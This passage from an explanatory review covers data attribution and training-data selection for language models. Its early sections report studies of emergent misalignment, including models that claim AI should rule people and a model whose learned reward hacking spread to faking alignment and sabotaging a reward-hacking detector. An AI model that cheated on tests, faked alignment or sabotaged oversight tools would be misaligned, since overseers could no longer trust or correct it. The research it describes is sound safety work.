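Tracing is harder when the training examples don't resemble the behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a set of unrelated open questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should rule over people. The original model gave none. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security class.

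An unexpected behaviour can emerge fairly suddenly during fine-tuning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can change the model's activations along only one direction. This direction rotated sharply during a short part of training, and broad misalignment emerged around the same time.

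In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some bad examples contribute more than others. They trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 SFT model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model with 12 combinations of seeds and data orders. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
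|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores contain information missing from the harmfulness ratings. But a developer who removed the most influential fifth of the examples would still have a badly misaligned model, because nearly all the remaining examples train it towards the same behaviour. Training on a well-chosen 5 per cent of the data produced misaligned answers up to 60 per cent of the time, more than training on the full dataset did.

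Some of these differences may reflect how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad career advice just under 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent normally. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, but partly carried over to other Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Paulo and colleagues computed the scores only at the last checkpoint. If influence peaks when the behaviour first appears, earlier checkpoints might identify different examples.

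### A shared direction inside the model

The change may be broad because bad advice, insecure code and hostile answers share an internal direction, learned in pretraining, that represents something like a villainous character. Strengthening this direction lowers the loss on all the bad examples at once. In terms of the kernel, training on one kind of harmful answer then raises the probability of many others.

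*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this with experiments on models that had not yet undergone the harmful fine-tuning. With one such direction added to its activations, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. However, only 9 of the model's 29 candidate directions produced coherent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues also cite experiments in which suppressing such directions reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, so a single direction probably isn't the whole cause.

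If the direction exists before fine-tuning, developers can use it to screen data in advance. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Persona Vectors*. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", they prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations. They then compare each training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model itself would give:

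$$\text{score} = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the average activation over the answer. If the training answer measures 2.5 along the vector and the model's own answer 0.5, the score is 2 and training should strengthen the trait. If the model's own answer already measures 2.4, the score is 0.1 and the example should change little. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that these scores predicted how training would shift a trait, and that they flagged some examples that an LLM filter had missed.

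*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by removing flagged data and retraining. The method took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. It worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions, but was unreliable when the data were maths solutions with mistakes.

A likely reason is that the persona score leaves out how training on one input, such as a maths problem, affects the answer to another, such as a question about revenge. Kowal and colleagues derive the score from influence functions by replacing both the Hessian and the kernel between the two inputs with identity matrices, so it reflects only whether an answer resembles the trait. Their own method, which keeps the gradients and uses the persona vector only to define the behaviour, gave better results on all four harmful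 datasets but was as slow as ordinary influence functions.

### From reward hacking to sabotage

Misbehaviour can also spread from cheating that the model discovers in RL. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could fail.

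As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. None of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but some misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

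The remedy resembles the security-class control in *Emergent Misalignment*. When researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So the effect of a rollout depends on what the prompt implies about it. A developer who examined only the code that the model wrote could not predict whether training on it would cause wider misbehaviour.

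### Data that look harmless

In all these cases, a careful reader could see that something was wrong with the training answers, but that was not true in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on the sequences, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Number sequences from a misaligned model also made models fine-tuned on them misaligned, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

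They prove a one-step version of this result. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights by $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The product of this movement with the teacher's is

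$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the input. If the teacher's step lowered its loss on owl questions, then to first order, a small enough step by the student can't raise that loss and usually lowers it. For example, let $\delta$ be proportional to (1, 2) and the slopes on an unrelated input be (−3, 1). The student's step is then proportional to (3, −1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the step's dot product with (1, 2) is still positive.

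The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. It covers one small step of imitating the teacher's full output, whereas the language-model students trained on sampled text for many steps. It also assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, because otherwise the difference between their outputs would not reflect only what the teacher learned. In the experiments, traits passed between copies of the same model but mostly did not pass between different models.

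Filtering data by content therefore can't rule out unwanted traits when the model that wrote the data shares the student's starting weights. Self-distillation meets this condition by design. Olmo 3's SFT answers came mainly from unrelated models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer there.

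## Do gradients choose better supervised training data than cheaper methods?

Developers can also use gradients before training, to choose examples from a large pool. They start with a query set, a handful of solved examples of the target task, and look for candidates that should lower the loss on that set. Gradients predict this loss better than measures that need less computation. But training on the chosen data often raises task scores little or not at all, and choosing the data can take more computation than training on the whole pool.

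### How LESS scores a candidate

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, to language models trained with Adam. For each target task, they wanted to find the most useful 5 per cent of about 270,000 instructions with answers.

An example's influence depends on the weights during training, and those weights depend on which examples the developer chose. LESS avoids this circularity with a short warm-up, which trains a LoRA adapter on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each one. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks when trained on data selected with gradients from these checkpoints. When the gradients came from the original model instead, it averaged 46.2, about the same as with random data (46.0). The test with the original model also had to leave out the Adam correction,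 so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference.

At each checkpoint, LESS computes every candidate's gradient for the LoRA weights only. It then works out the step that Adam would take on that candidate:

$$\Gamma = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The warm-up supplies both averages, and the candidate's own gradient updates them.

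LESS compares the query's gradient with the Adam step for the candidate example, not with the candidate's plain gradient, because Adam's rescaling can turn a predicted benefit into a predicted harm, as in the earlier two-weight example.

These vectors are too long to store for every example, so LESS multiplies each one by the same random matrix, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. This roughly preserves dot products. For two vectors of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, so very small differences in score are unreliable.

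The influence of candidate $p$ on query $q$ is then

$$\text{score}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_q(\theta_i),\, \Gamma_p(\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. TracIn uses a dot product, which would favour short answers. The loss is an average over tokens, so the gradients of different tokens partly cancel in a long answer and leave a shorter vector. The cosine ignores the vector's length.

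Many benchmarks have subtasks, such as the different languages in a multilingual test. LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask, gives each candidate its best score on any subtask, and keeps the top 5 per cent. On three models from 2023, training on the selected examples beat training on randomly chosen ones by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It also beat training on the whole pool in five of nine comparisons, which suggests that some of the other data were useless or harmful for the target task.

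### Comparing hidden vectors

RDS+, which Ivison and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a cheaper alternative that compares the model's internal representations of the texts. It runs each text through the original model and takes a weighted average of the hidden vectors $h_i$ at its $L$ tokens:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}.$$

In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens count more, presumably because their vectors reflect more of the text. The score is the cosine between a candidate's weighted average and a query's. Computing it requires no warm-up and no backward pass (the part of a training step that computes the gradients).

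RDS+ measures how similar the model's hidden vectors are for two texts, but not what the model still gets wrong on them. In the one-step formula, the effect of one example on another depends on both the similarity and the errors. Xia and colleagues illustrate the risk of selecting by similarity alone with a Bengali question whose answer is in an accompanying passage. An older method based on hidden vectors chose Bengali examples of hate-speech detection, while LESS chose an English example that also asked for an answer from a passage.

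### Turning scores into a training set

A selector with several queries also needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose that we can keep two of these four candidates.

| Candidate | Score for query 1 | Score for query 2 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

LESS would select the two candidates with the highest scores, A and B, but neither is much use for query 2. A round-robin rule goes through the queries in turn and selects the best remaining candidate for each, so it selects A for query 1 and C for query 2.

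Another family of rules comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. A simple version gives each query one vote, split equally among its nearest candidates. If the three nearest are A, B and D for query 1 and C, D and B for query 2, then B and D each get two thirds of a vote and are selected, although neither is the best choice for either query.

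In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared these rules using the same LESS scores. Round-robin tended to work best with small training sets, and two transport rules did better with larger ones. LESS's own rule did worse than the others on three of five tasks, perhaps because the examples it chose matched only some of the queries. With a different pool of candidates, no rule was consistently better than the others.

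### Query loss and task scores

Nayak and colleagues used the round-robin rule with every scoring method so that they could compare the scoring alone. The pool held about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, an instruction dataset from 2023. The five tasks were difficult reasoning puzzles (BBH), coding (Codex), grade-school maths (GSM8K), multilingual questions about a passage (TyDiQA), and academic questions (MMLU-Pro). The query sets had 8 to 81 examples, and the training sets had 500 to 10,000.

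One test ranked the pool of training examples by similarity to the queries, split it into ten groups, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the query loss rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest. With RDS+ and an off-the-shelf text-embedding model, the loss followed no such consistent pattern, and the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest loss.

This is good evidence that gradients measure what they are supposed to, but the test favours them because LESS chooses examples to lower the loss on the query set, and the test measures loss on those same queries. When the researchers compared task scores for the closest groups, the embedding model beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite its higher query loss. Query loss depends on the probability of one reference answer, while the task score depends on what the model writes, so a model can become better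 at imitating eight worked solutions without solving more problems.

With larger training sets from Tulu V2, LESS gave Llama-2-7B the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random selection often did worse than targeted selection at 500 or 1,000 examples but became hard to beat as the number of examples grew. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B did better without fine-tuning than after training on selected data.

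The rankings also changed with the data pool. Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer dataset made for Olmo 3. LESS still predicted query loss well, but RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept its advantage on TyDiQA.

One reason the gains shrink as the budget grows is that large random samples contain useful examples too. If 5 per cent of the pool is useful, a random 500 includes about 25 useful examples and a random 10,000 includes about 500, which may be enough to learn a format or a simple skill. Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the advantage over random choice, part of which falls as $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the dimension of the vectors. With $d = 8192$, however, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by less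 than 0.1 per cent, so it explains almost none of the shrinkage at that dimension.

### Gradients from a forward pass

Computing full gradients may also be unnecessary. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, use only the gradient of the output layer. For an example $p$, this gradient is

$$g_p = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\pi_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, $h_t$ is the hidden vector, and $\alpha_t$ is zero for prompt tokens. A forward pass already produces $\pi_t$ and $h_t$, so LESSER needs no backward pass.

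The dot product of two such gradients is

$$\langle g_p, g_q\rangle = \sum_{t,s}\alpha_t\alpha_s\,\langle \pi_t-e_{y_t},\,\pi_s-e_{y_s}\rangle\,\langle h_t,h_s\rangle.$$

LESSER therefore uses the same hidden vectors as RDS+ but multiplies their similarity by the similarity of the model's errors. For example, suppose the model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each in two contexts with the same hidden vector. If A is correct in both, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) both times and their dot product is +0.5. If A is correct in one and B in the other, the errors have opposite signs and the dot product is −0.5, which means that training on one example would make the other's answer less likely. The formula leaves out the changes that training makes below the output layer.

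Zhang and colleagues used the same Tulu V2 pool and tasks with four models. LESSER needed 9.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than LESS to compute its gradient features. Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, its scores differed by an average of 1.3 points from LESS, 2.2 from RDS+ and 2.6 from random choice.

These averages measure how far apart the scores are, regardless of which method scored higher. If LESSER beat a rival by 3 points on one task and lost by 3 on another, the average distance would be 3 and the average gain zero. When we calculate average gains from the published scores, LESSER is 0.2 points below LESS and 2.1 above random choice. A single result strongly affects the comparison with random choice. On GSM8K, Olmo 3 scored 73.6 after training on LESSER's selection but 28.7 after training on 5,000 random examples, with large differences between the random-example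 runs. Without that result, the average distance from random choice falls from 2.6 to 1.9 and the average gain from 2.1 to 1.4.

The table averages the published scores over the four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 7B), each trained on 10,000 examples.

| Task | LESS | LESSER | RDS+ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 64.4 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.9 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
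| GSM8K | 53.7 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| Codex | 64.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| BBH | 57.2 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 53.6 |

Gradients have a clear advantage only on TyDiQA. The gap there is larger with 1,000 examples, where LESS scores 63.7, LESSER 61.3, random choice 57.4 and RDS+ 53.4. A plausible reason is that similarity between hidden vectors finds the right language but the wrong task, as it did in the Bengali example.

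Much of LESS's advantage on MMLU-Pro in Nayak and colleagues' experiments may have come from teaching the answer format. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models and tested each one with five worked examples in the prompt, because many fine-tuned models otherwise didn't answer in the expected format. In the MMLU-Pro row, which reports the results with these examples, the methods scored almost the same.

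### Different examples, similar batches

LESS and LESSER reach similar scores with largely different data. When each chose 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, the average overlap was equivalent to about 360 examples, compared with about 130 expected by chance. Across models and tasks, the median rank correlation between output-layer and full gradients was only 0.52.

However, training averages gradients over a batch, so it matters less which examples are in it. Suppose each example's gradient has a shared useful part of length 0.1 and an unrelated part of length 1. The cosine between two such gradients is about 0.01. Averaging over a batch of 128 leaves the useful part at 0.1, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and shrink to about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. The cosine between the averaged gradients of two batches with no examples in common is then about 0.56.

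Zhang and colleagues measured this with real batches of 128, after subtracting the average gradient of the pool. The median cosine similarity between batches chosen by LESSER and batches chosen by LESS was 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection and 0.03 between RDS+ and LESS batches. Both gradient methods achieved over 80 per cent of their reduction in query loss within the first ten of 80 updates, when the weights were still close to those used for the measurement.

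This explains how the two selections can produce a similar query loss. It explains their similar task scores less well, because RDS+ scored within half a point of both methods on average even though its batches pushed the model in almost unrelated directions.

### What selection costs

Scoring a large pool can take far more compute than training on the few examples selected from it. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' compute figures for the Tulu V2 pool, with the compute needed to score every example with LESSER set to 1.

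| Computation | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Scoring the pool with LESSER | 1 |
| Scoring the pool with LESS, without the warm-up | 9.7 |
| Training on 10,000 examples for two epochs | 0.3 |
| Training on the whole pool for two epochs | 6 |

Scoring with LESS takes more compute than training on the full dataset. It would take an estimated 56 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with just over 3 for LESSER. LESSER is about four times faster because it uses only the original model instead of four checkpoints, and even a single LESS checkpoint takes 4.4 times as long as LESSER. RDS+ takes about as much compute as LESSER.

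Comparisons at equal numbers of training examples therefore favour selection. The compute needed to score the pool with LESSER and train on 10,000 examples would be enough to train on about 43,000 random ones. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yin and Rush in which the compute used for selection could outweigh its benefit.

Selecting data with gradients takes less compute per task if the developer has many target tasks, because the gradients can be reused. Computing them took Xia and colleagues 48 GPU hours, but selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute. Over 50 tasks, the gradients would take about one GPU hour per task.

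A small model can also score data for a larger one. Nayak and colleagues used gradients from SmolLM-135M to select training data for Llama-2-7B, which is about 50 times larger. The selected data matched or beat randomly chosen data on all five tasks. Data selected with the slightly larger Pythia-160M often did no better than random data, so a developer would have to test a small model before relying on it.

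### Reusing old gradients

A developer who selects data repeatedly during training can reuse gradients from an earlier checkpoint. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, combined candidate gradients that were 40 training steps old with fresh query gradients. This ranked the pool almost the same way as using fresh gradients for both, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. But the top tenth still missed 10 to 22 per cent of the examples that fresh gradients would have selected, because small errors can move candidates across the cut-off.

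Most of those candidates also ranked near the top with the old gradients. Su and colleagues therefore recomputed gradients for only the top 30 per cent, and this was enough to recover the correct top tenth in all seven settings. It cut a selection round from 67 minutes to 20. The first round still needs every gradient, so two rounds together are only 1.5 times faster.

They also found that accurate scores can lead to a bad choice of examples. They selected 1,000 examples to improve Qwen3-4B at GSM8K from a pool with equal numbers of GSM8K problems and general instructions from the Dolly dataset. The highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems, most of them short.

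| Selection | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 26.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
| Highest scores within quotas, all gradients fresh | 55.3% |
| Highest scores within quotas, 30% of gradients fresh | 51.0% |

The quotas required equal numbers from each source and a range of prompt lengths. Surprisingly, replacing half of the maths problems with general instructions greatly improved results on a maths test. The strict scoring, which required an exact answer within 256 tokens, may partly explain this. Retraining on an identical selection changed accuracy by up to 8.9 points, so the 4-point gap between the last two rows could be noise, but the gains from quotas are much larger than 8.9 points.

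### Choosing reasoning data and limiting forgetting

These experiments give little reason to prefer gradients for choosing reasoning data. LESS scored slightly higher on BBH in the comparison with 10,000 examples, but RDS+ scored higher on GSM8K and often matched or beat LESS on both benchmarks when selecting from the Dolci pool. Nayak and colleagues suspect that RDS+ benefits from choosing longer examples, which may each teach the model more. A comparison at equal numbers of tokens would separate the effect of length from the quality of the selection.

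The evidence also comes mostly from short solutions. Nayak and colleagues limited training texts to 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for Dolci, while the reasoning traces of recent models can be several times longer. Xia and colleagues warn that a gradient averaged over a long answer may be a poorer measure of the answer's usefulness. In a long trace, a few decisive steps could have little effect on an average taken over thousands of routine tokens.

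To limit forgetting, a developer could add a second query set made of old tasks and reject candidates that are predicted to raise the loss on it. For example, the developer would choose a candidate that scores 0.7 on the new task and 0.1 on the old ones over one that scores 0.9 and −0.6. This follows from the gradient formula, but the main experiments in these studies measured only the target tasks or closely related ones. Nayak and colleagues selected data for all five of their tasks at once and got results close to those from selecting for each task separately, which suggests that one training set can serve several query sets.

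Such a filter would protect only the abilities that the old queries represent, and lower loss on those queries wouldn't guarantee better answers. It also couldn't change who wrote the answers in the pool. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL, training on the model's own fresh answers limited forgetting more than the choice of loss did. So having the model write new answers to the selected prompts and keeping the correct ones might protect old abilities better than a more accurate influence score would.

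## Which problems should a model train on in reinforcement learning?

In RL, a model learns most from problems that it sometimes solves. The developer supplies only the problems, so each one's usefulness depends on how the current model responds. Choosing problems by success rate takes little compute and gives a modest early advantage. Choosing them by gradients takes more compute, and it has helped most when the pool contained many unreliable or irrelevant problems.

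### Aiming at half-solved problems

GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. DAPO, the GRPO variant with separate clipping limits, uses dynamic sampling, which discards these groups after the model has generated them and tries other problems until the batch is full. This can waste many answers. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight are all wrong, so it generates about 24 answers for every usable group.

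A developer can avoid this waste by predicting in advance how likely the model is to solve each problem. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, giving every method the same budget of generated tokens. At each step, the filter drew 24 maths problems and predicted the model's chance of solving each one from the model's hidden vector at the end of the problem. The model then trained on the six problems whose predicted chance was nearest 50 per cent, plus two chosen at random.

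The filter raised accuracy on held-out problems by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The other four models did not clearly improve on the same pool. Dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points because the discarded answers used part of the budget.

At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. The difficulty of the pool predicted the gains better than this increase did, although the increase is the usual explanation for why problems near 50 per cent help. The filter helped mainly when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, so that aiming at 50 per cent meant choosing easier problems. To test this, Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at 25 per cent instead. Both models that had benefited ended up less accurate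 than with the 50 per cent target, by 2.8 and 1.0 points, and the gain over ordinary GRPO disappeared.

The filter's gain also came mostly from faster early learning. Training Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long shrank the filter's lead from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is within sampling error of zero. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter, so it makes sense to try a higher learning rate before building a selector.

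### Why a problem's value changes

Other evidence favours harder problems. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) cites 2025 work by Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO produced the largest gains when training on problems that were difficult for the base model, given a budget for only a fixed number of labelled problems.

The two results may differ because the experiments held different quantities fixed. Singh and colleagues limited the amount of generated text, which failed attempts use up. With a fixed number of problems, the model can return to each one many times, so a hard problem stays useful for longer. If the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, about 57 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. That share rises to 99 per cent when the success rate reaches 50 per cent, and falls to 8 per cent when it reaches 99 per cent. A problem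 that the model already solves 90 per cent of the time starts near the end of this range.

A ranking of problems made before training therefore goes out of date, because problems that were too hard become useful and useful ones become too easy. As the model masters the easier problems, the ones it never solves also make up a growing share of the rest.

### When every attempt fails

On very hard problems, luck can determine whether the model learns anything. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that in a small artificial world, whether RL taught a new behaviour depended on the expected number of groups containing a success that used it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A run with 1,000 groups of eight attempts would have an average of 0.8 groups with a success, and a 45 per cent chance of having none. Two runs with identical settings could therefore lead to opposite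 conclusions about whether RL can teach the behaviour.

More sampling is one remedy, but several recent methods use the reference solution to produce a success sooner. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, does this with a temporary LoRA adapter:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the program picks out the problems on which all of them fail.
2. The adapter trains for a few steps on the reference solutions to those problems, while the original weights stay fixed.
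3. The model tries the problems again with the adapter attached, and any correct answers replace failed ones in the batch.
4. The RL update changes only the original weights, and the program discards the adapter.

The new answers come from the model with the adapter, so the update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability without the adapter to its probability with it. If the adapter raised a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.40, that token contributes only a twentieth as much as it otherwise would. The steps the model most needed help with therefore count least, which is one reason to keep the adapter's changes small.

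About 43 per cent of the groups that had failed completely became usable. On a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, LSPO beat the same recipe without the adapter by an average of 3.8 points over 16 scores on maths tests. The comparison used five runs of each method, more than most such studies use. However, it used each method's best scores among checkpoints tested on the benchmarks themselves, and LSPO involved extra training and sampling at every step. Its largest gain, 10.7 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about three problems.

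Ding also reviews other approaches. Many put a hint in the prompt, such as the first part of the reference solution or advice written by another model. The model may then copy the answer from the hint, and training would reward the copying. Replay methods reuse earlier groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so they can't help with problems the model has never solved. Methods that penalize wrong answers even when a whole group fails take much less compute, but they only push the model away from the failures it has produced, without guiding it towards a solution.

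### How few problems are enough?

If many problems give little signal, a developer may be able to drop most of them. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 maths problems and recorded the average reward on each problem after every pass through the data. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average for the whole set:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2},$$

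where $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$ and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems. Suppose the average reward is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over three passes. A problem with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.98. A problem the model always solves scores 0, and so does one with a reward of 0 every time. The score is therefore partly another way of dropping problems that are too easy or too hard.

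They kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again.

| Training problems | Average on three maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| All 8,523 | 57.0% |
| 1,389 at random | 49.4% |
| 1,389 chosen by LIMR | 58.1% |

The smaller set matched the full one, but its 1.1-point lead is too small to show that it was better, because two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The method saves no compute the first time it is used, since the scores come from a training run on all the data. Li and colleagues tested the method on only one model.

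The large loss from choosing problems at random may be specific to their set-up. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems chosen at random from another collection. The model averaged 35.9 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 36.7 per cent after training on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

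Their best-known result came from training on copies of a single problem, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same as training on all 1,209 problems. Another problem that worked well on its own asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do everything except calculate the final cube root reliably. Before training, 58 per cent of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, and only 6 per cent matched the 12.8 in the answer key.

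The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem. Training on almost any one of the problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, and the exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward. Rewarding only high entropy, without checking any answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, with either one problem or the full set, to fixing the format of the answers, though they argue that some problems give a further gain.

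Test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps after accuracy on the training problem had approached 100 per cent, possibly because rare mistakes still provided a training signal. At a success rate of 99 per cent, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step would still contain a wrong answer. After about 1,400 steps, the model's solutions to the training problem mixed the right calculation with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

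### Does one-problem training hold up elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a distilled DeepSeek model. A later paper, *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), reports less favourable results. One-shot RL raised a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's average score from 37.8 to 43.5, about half the gain from ordinary GRPO, which raised it to 49.6. The 7-billion-weight version reached 46.8 with one-shot RL and 54.1 with GRPO. The paper attributes the weaker results to updates based on a single response, so its method may differ from Wang and colleagues', which uses many responses to one problem.

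Another experiment suggests that the content of the problem matters little. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of six problems separately, with rewards based on the model's own confidence instead of an answer key. The answers with the highest rewards were mostly wrong. Even so, the model's most likely answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Training had made the model more confident in what it already tended to do, which helped because those tendencies were good on the two unseen problems. Two problems are too few to show how often this happens.

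*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one maths problem can also improve results in subjects far from mathematics, which makes it even less likely that the model is learning the problem's subject matter. As with the random-reward experiments, a large gain from one problem is as much evidence about the starting model as about the training data.

### Estimating influence from stored answers

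Gradient methods try to estimate whether learning to solve a problem will help with the target task, which the model's success rate on the problem doesn't measure. These methods are also used in supervised training, but in RL, computing a problem's policy gradient requires sampling answers from the model, which is slow. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that with a 1.5-billion-weight model and long answers, sampling a batch took 320 seconds, while the forward and backward passes took 36 seconds.

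CROPI samples answers from the starting model once, before training, and reuses them. At the start of each training stage, it computes the current model's gradients on the stored answers, correcting for how much the probability of each token has changed since sampling. It then compresses the gradients, uses cosine similarity to compare each problem's gradient with that of a validation set of target problems, and trains on the 10 per cent of problems with the most similar gradients.

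On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all the data, not counting the compute used to sample and score the pool. After 1,000 steps, its average accuracy on the two target tests was 70.3 per cent, only slightly above the 69.4 per cent reached with the full dataset.

Stored answers also preserve the starting model's successes and failures. If all the stored answers to a problem are wrong, their advantages are zero, so the problem provides no gradient even after the model has learned to solve it. Correcting for changed probabilities doesn't help, because the correction multiplies the advantages, which are zero.

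### Sampling afresh

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids stale answers by sampling new ones from the current model in every round. It samples 16 answers per problem for 5,120 candidate problems and up to 200 validation problems. It then averages the policy gradients of the validation problems, ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their gradients to that average, and in the standard setting trains on the top quarter.

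In that setting, training uses 128 answers per selected problem, or 163,840 in total, and selection uses at most another 85,120. Selection therefore adds at most 52 per cent more answers, while the paper puts the extra compute at about 65 per cent.

Yang and colleagues tested GradAlign in three difficult settings:

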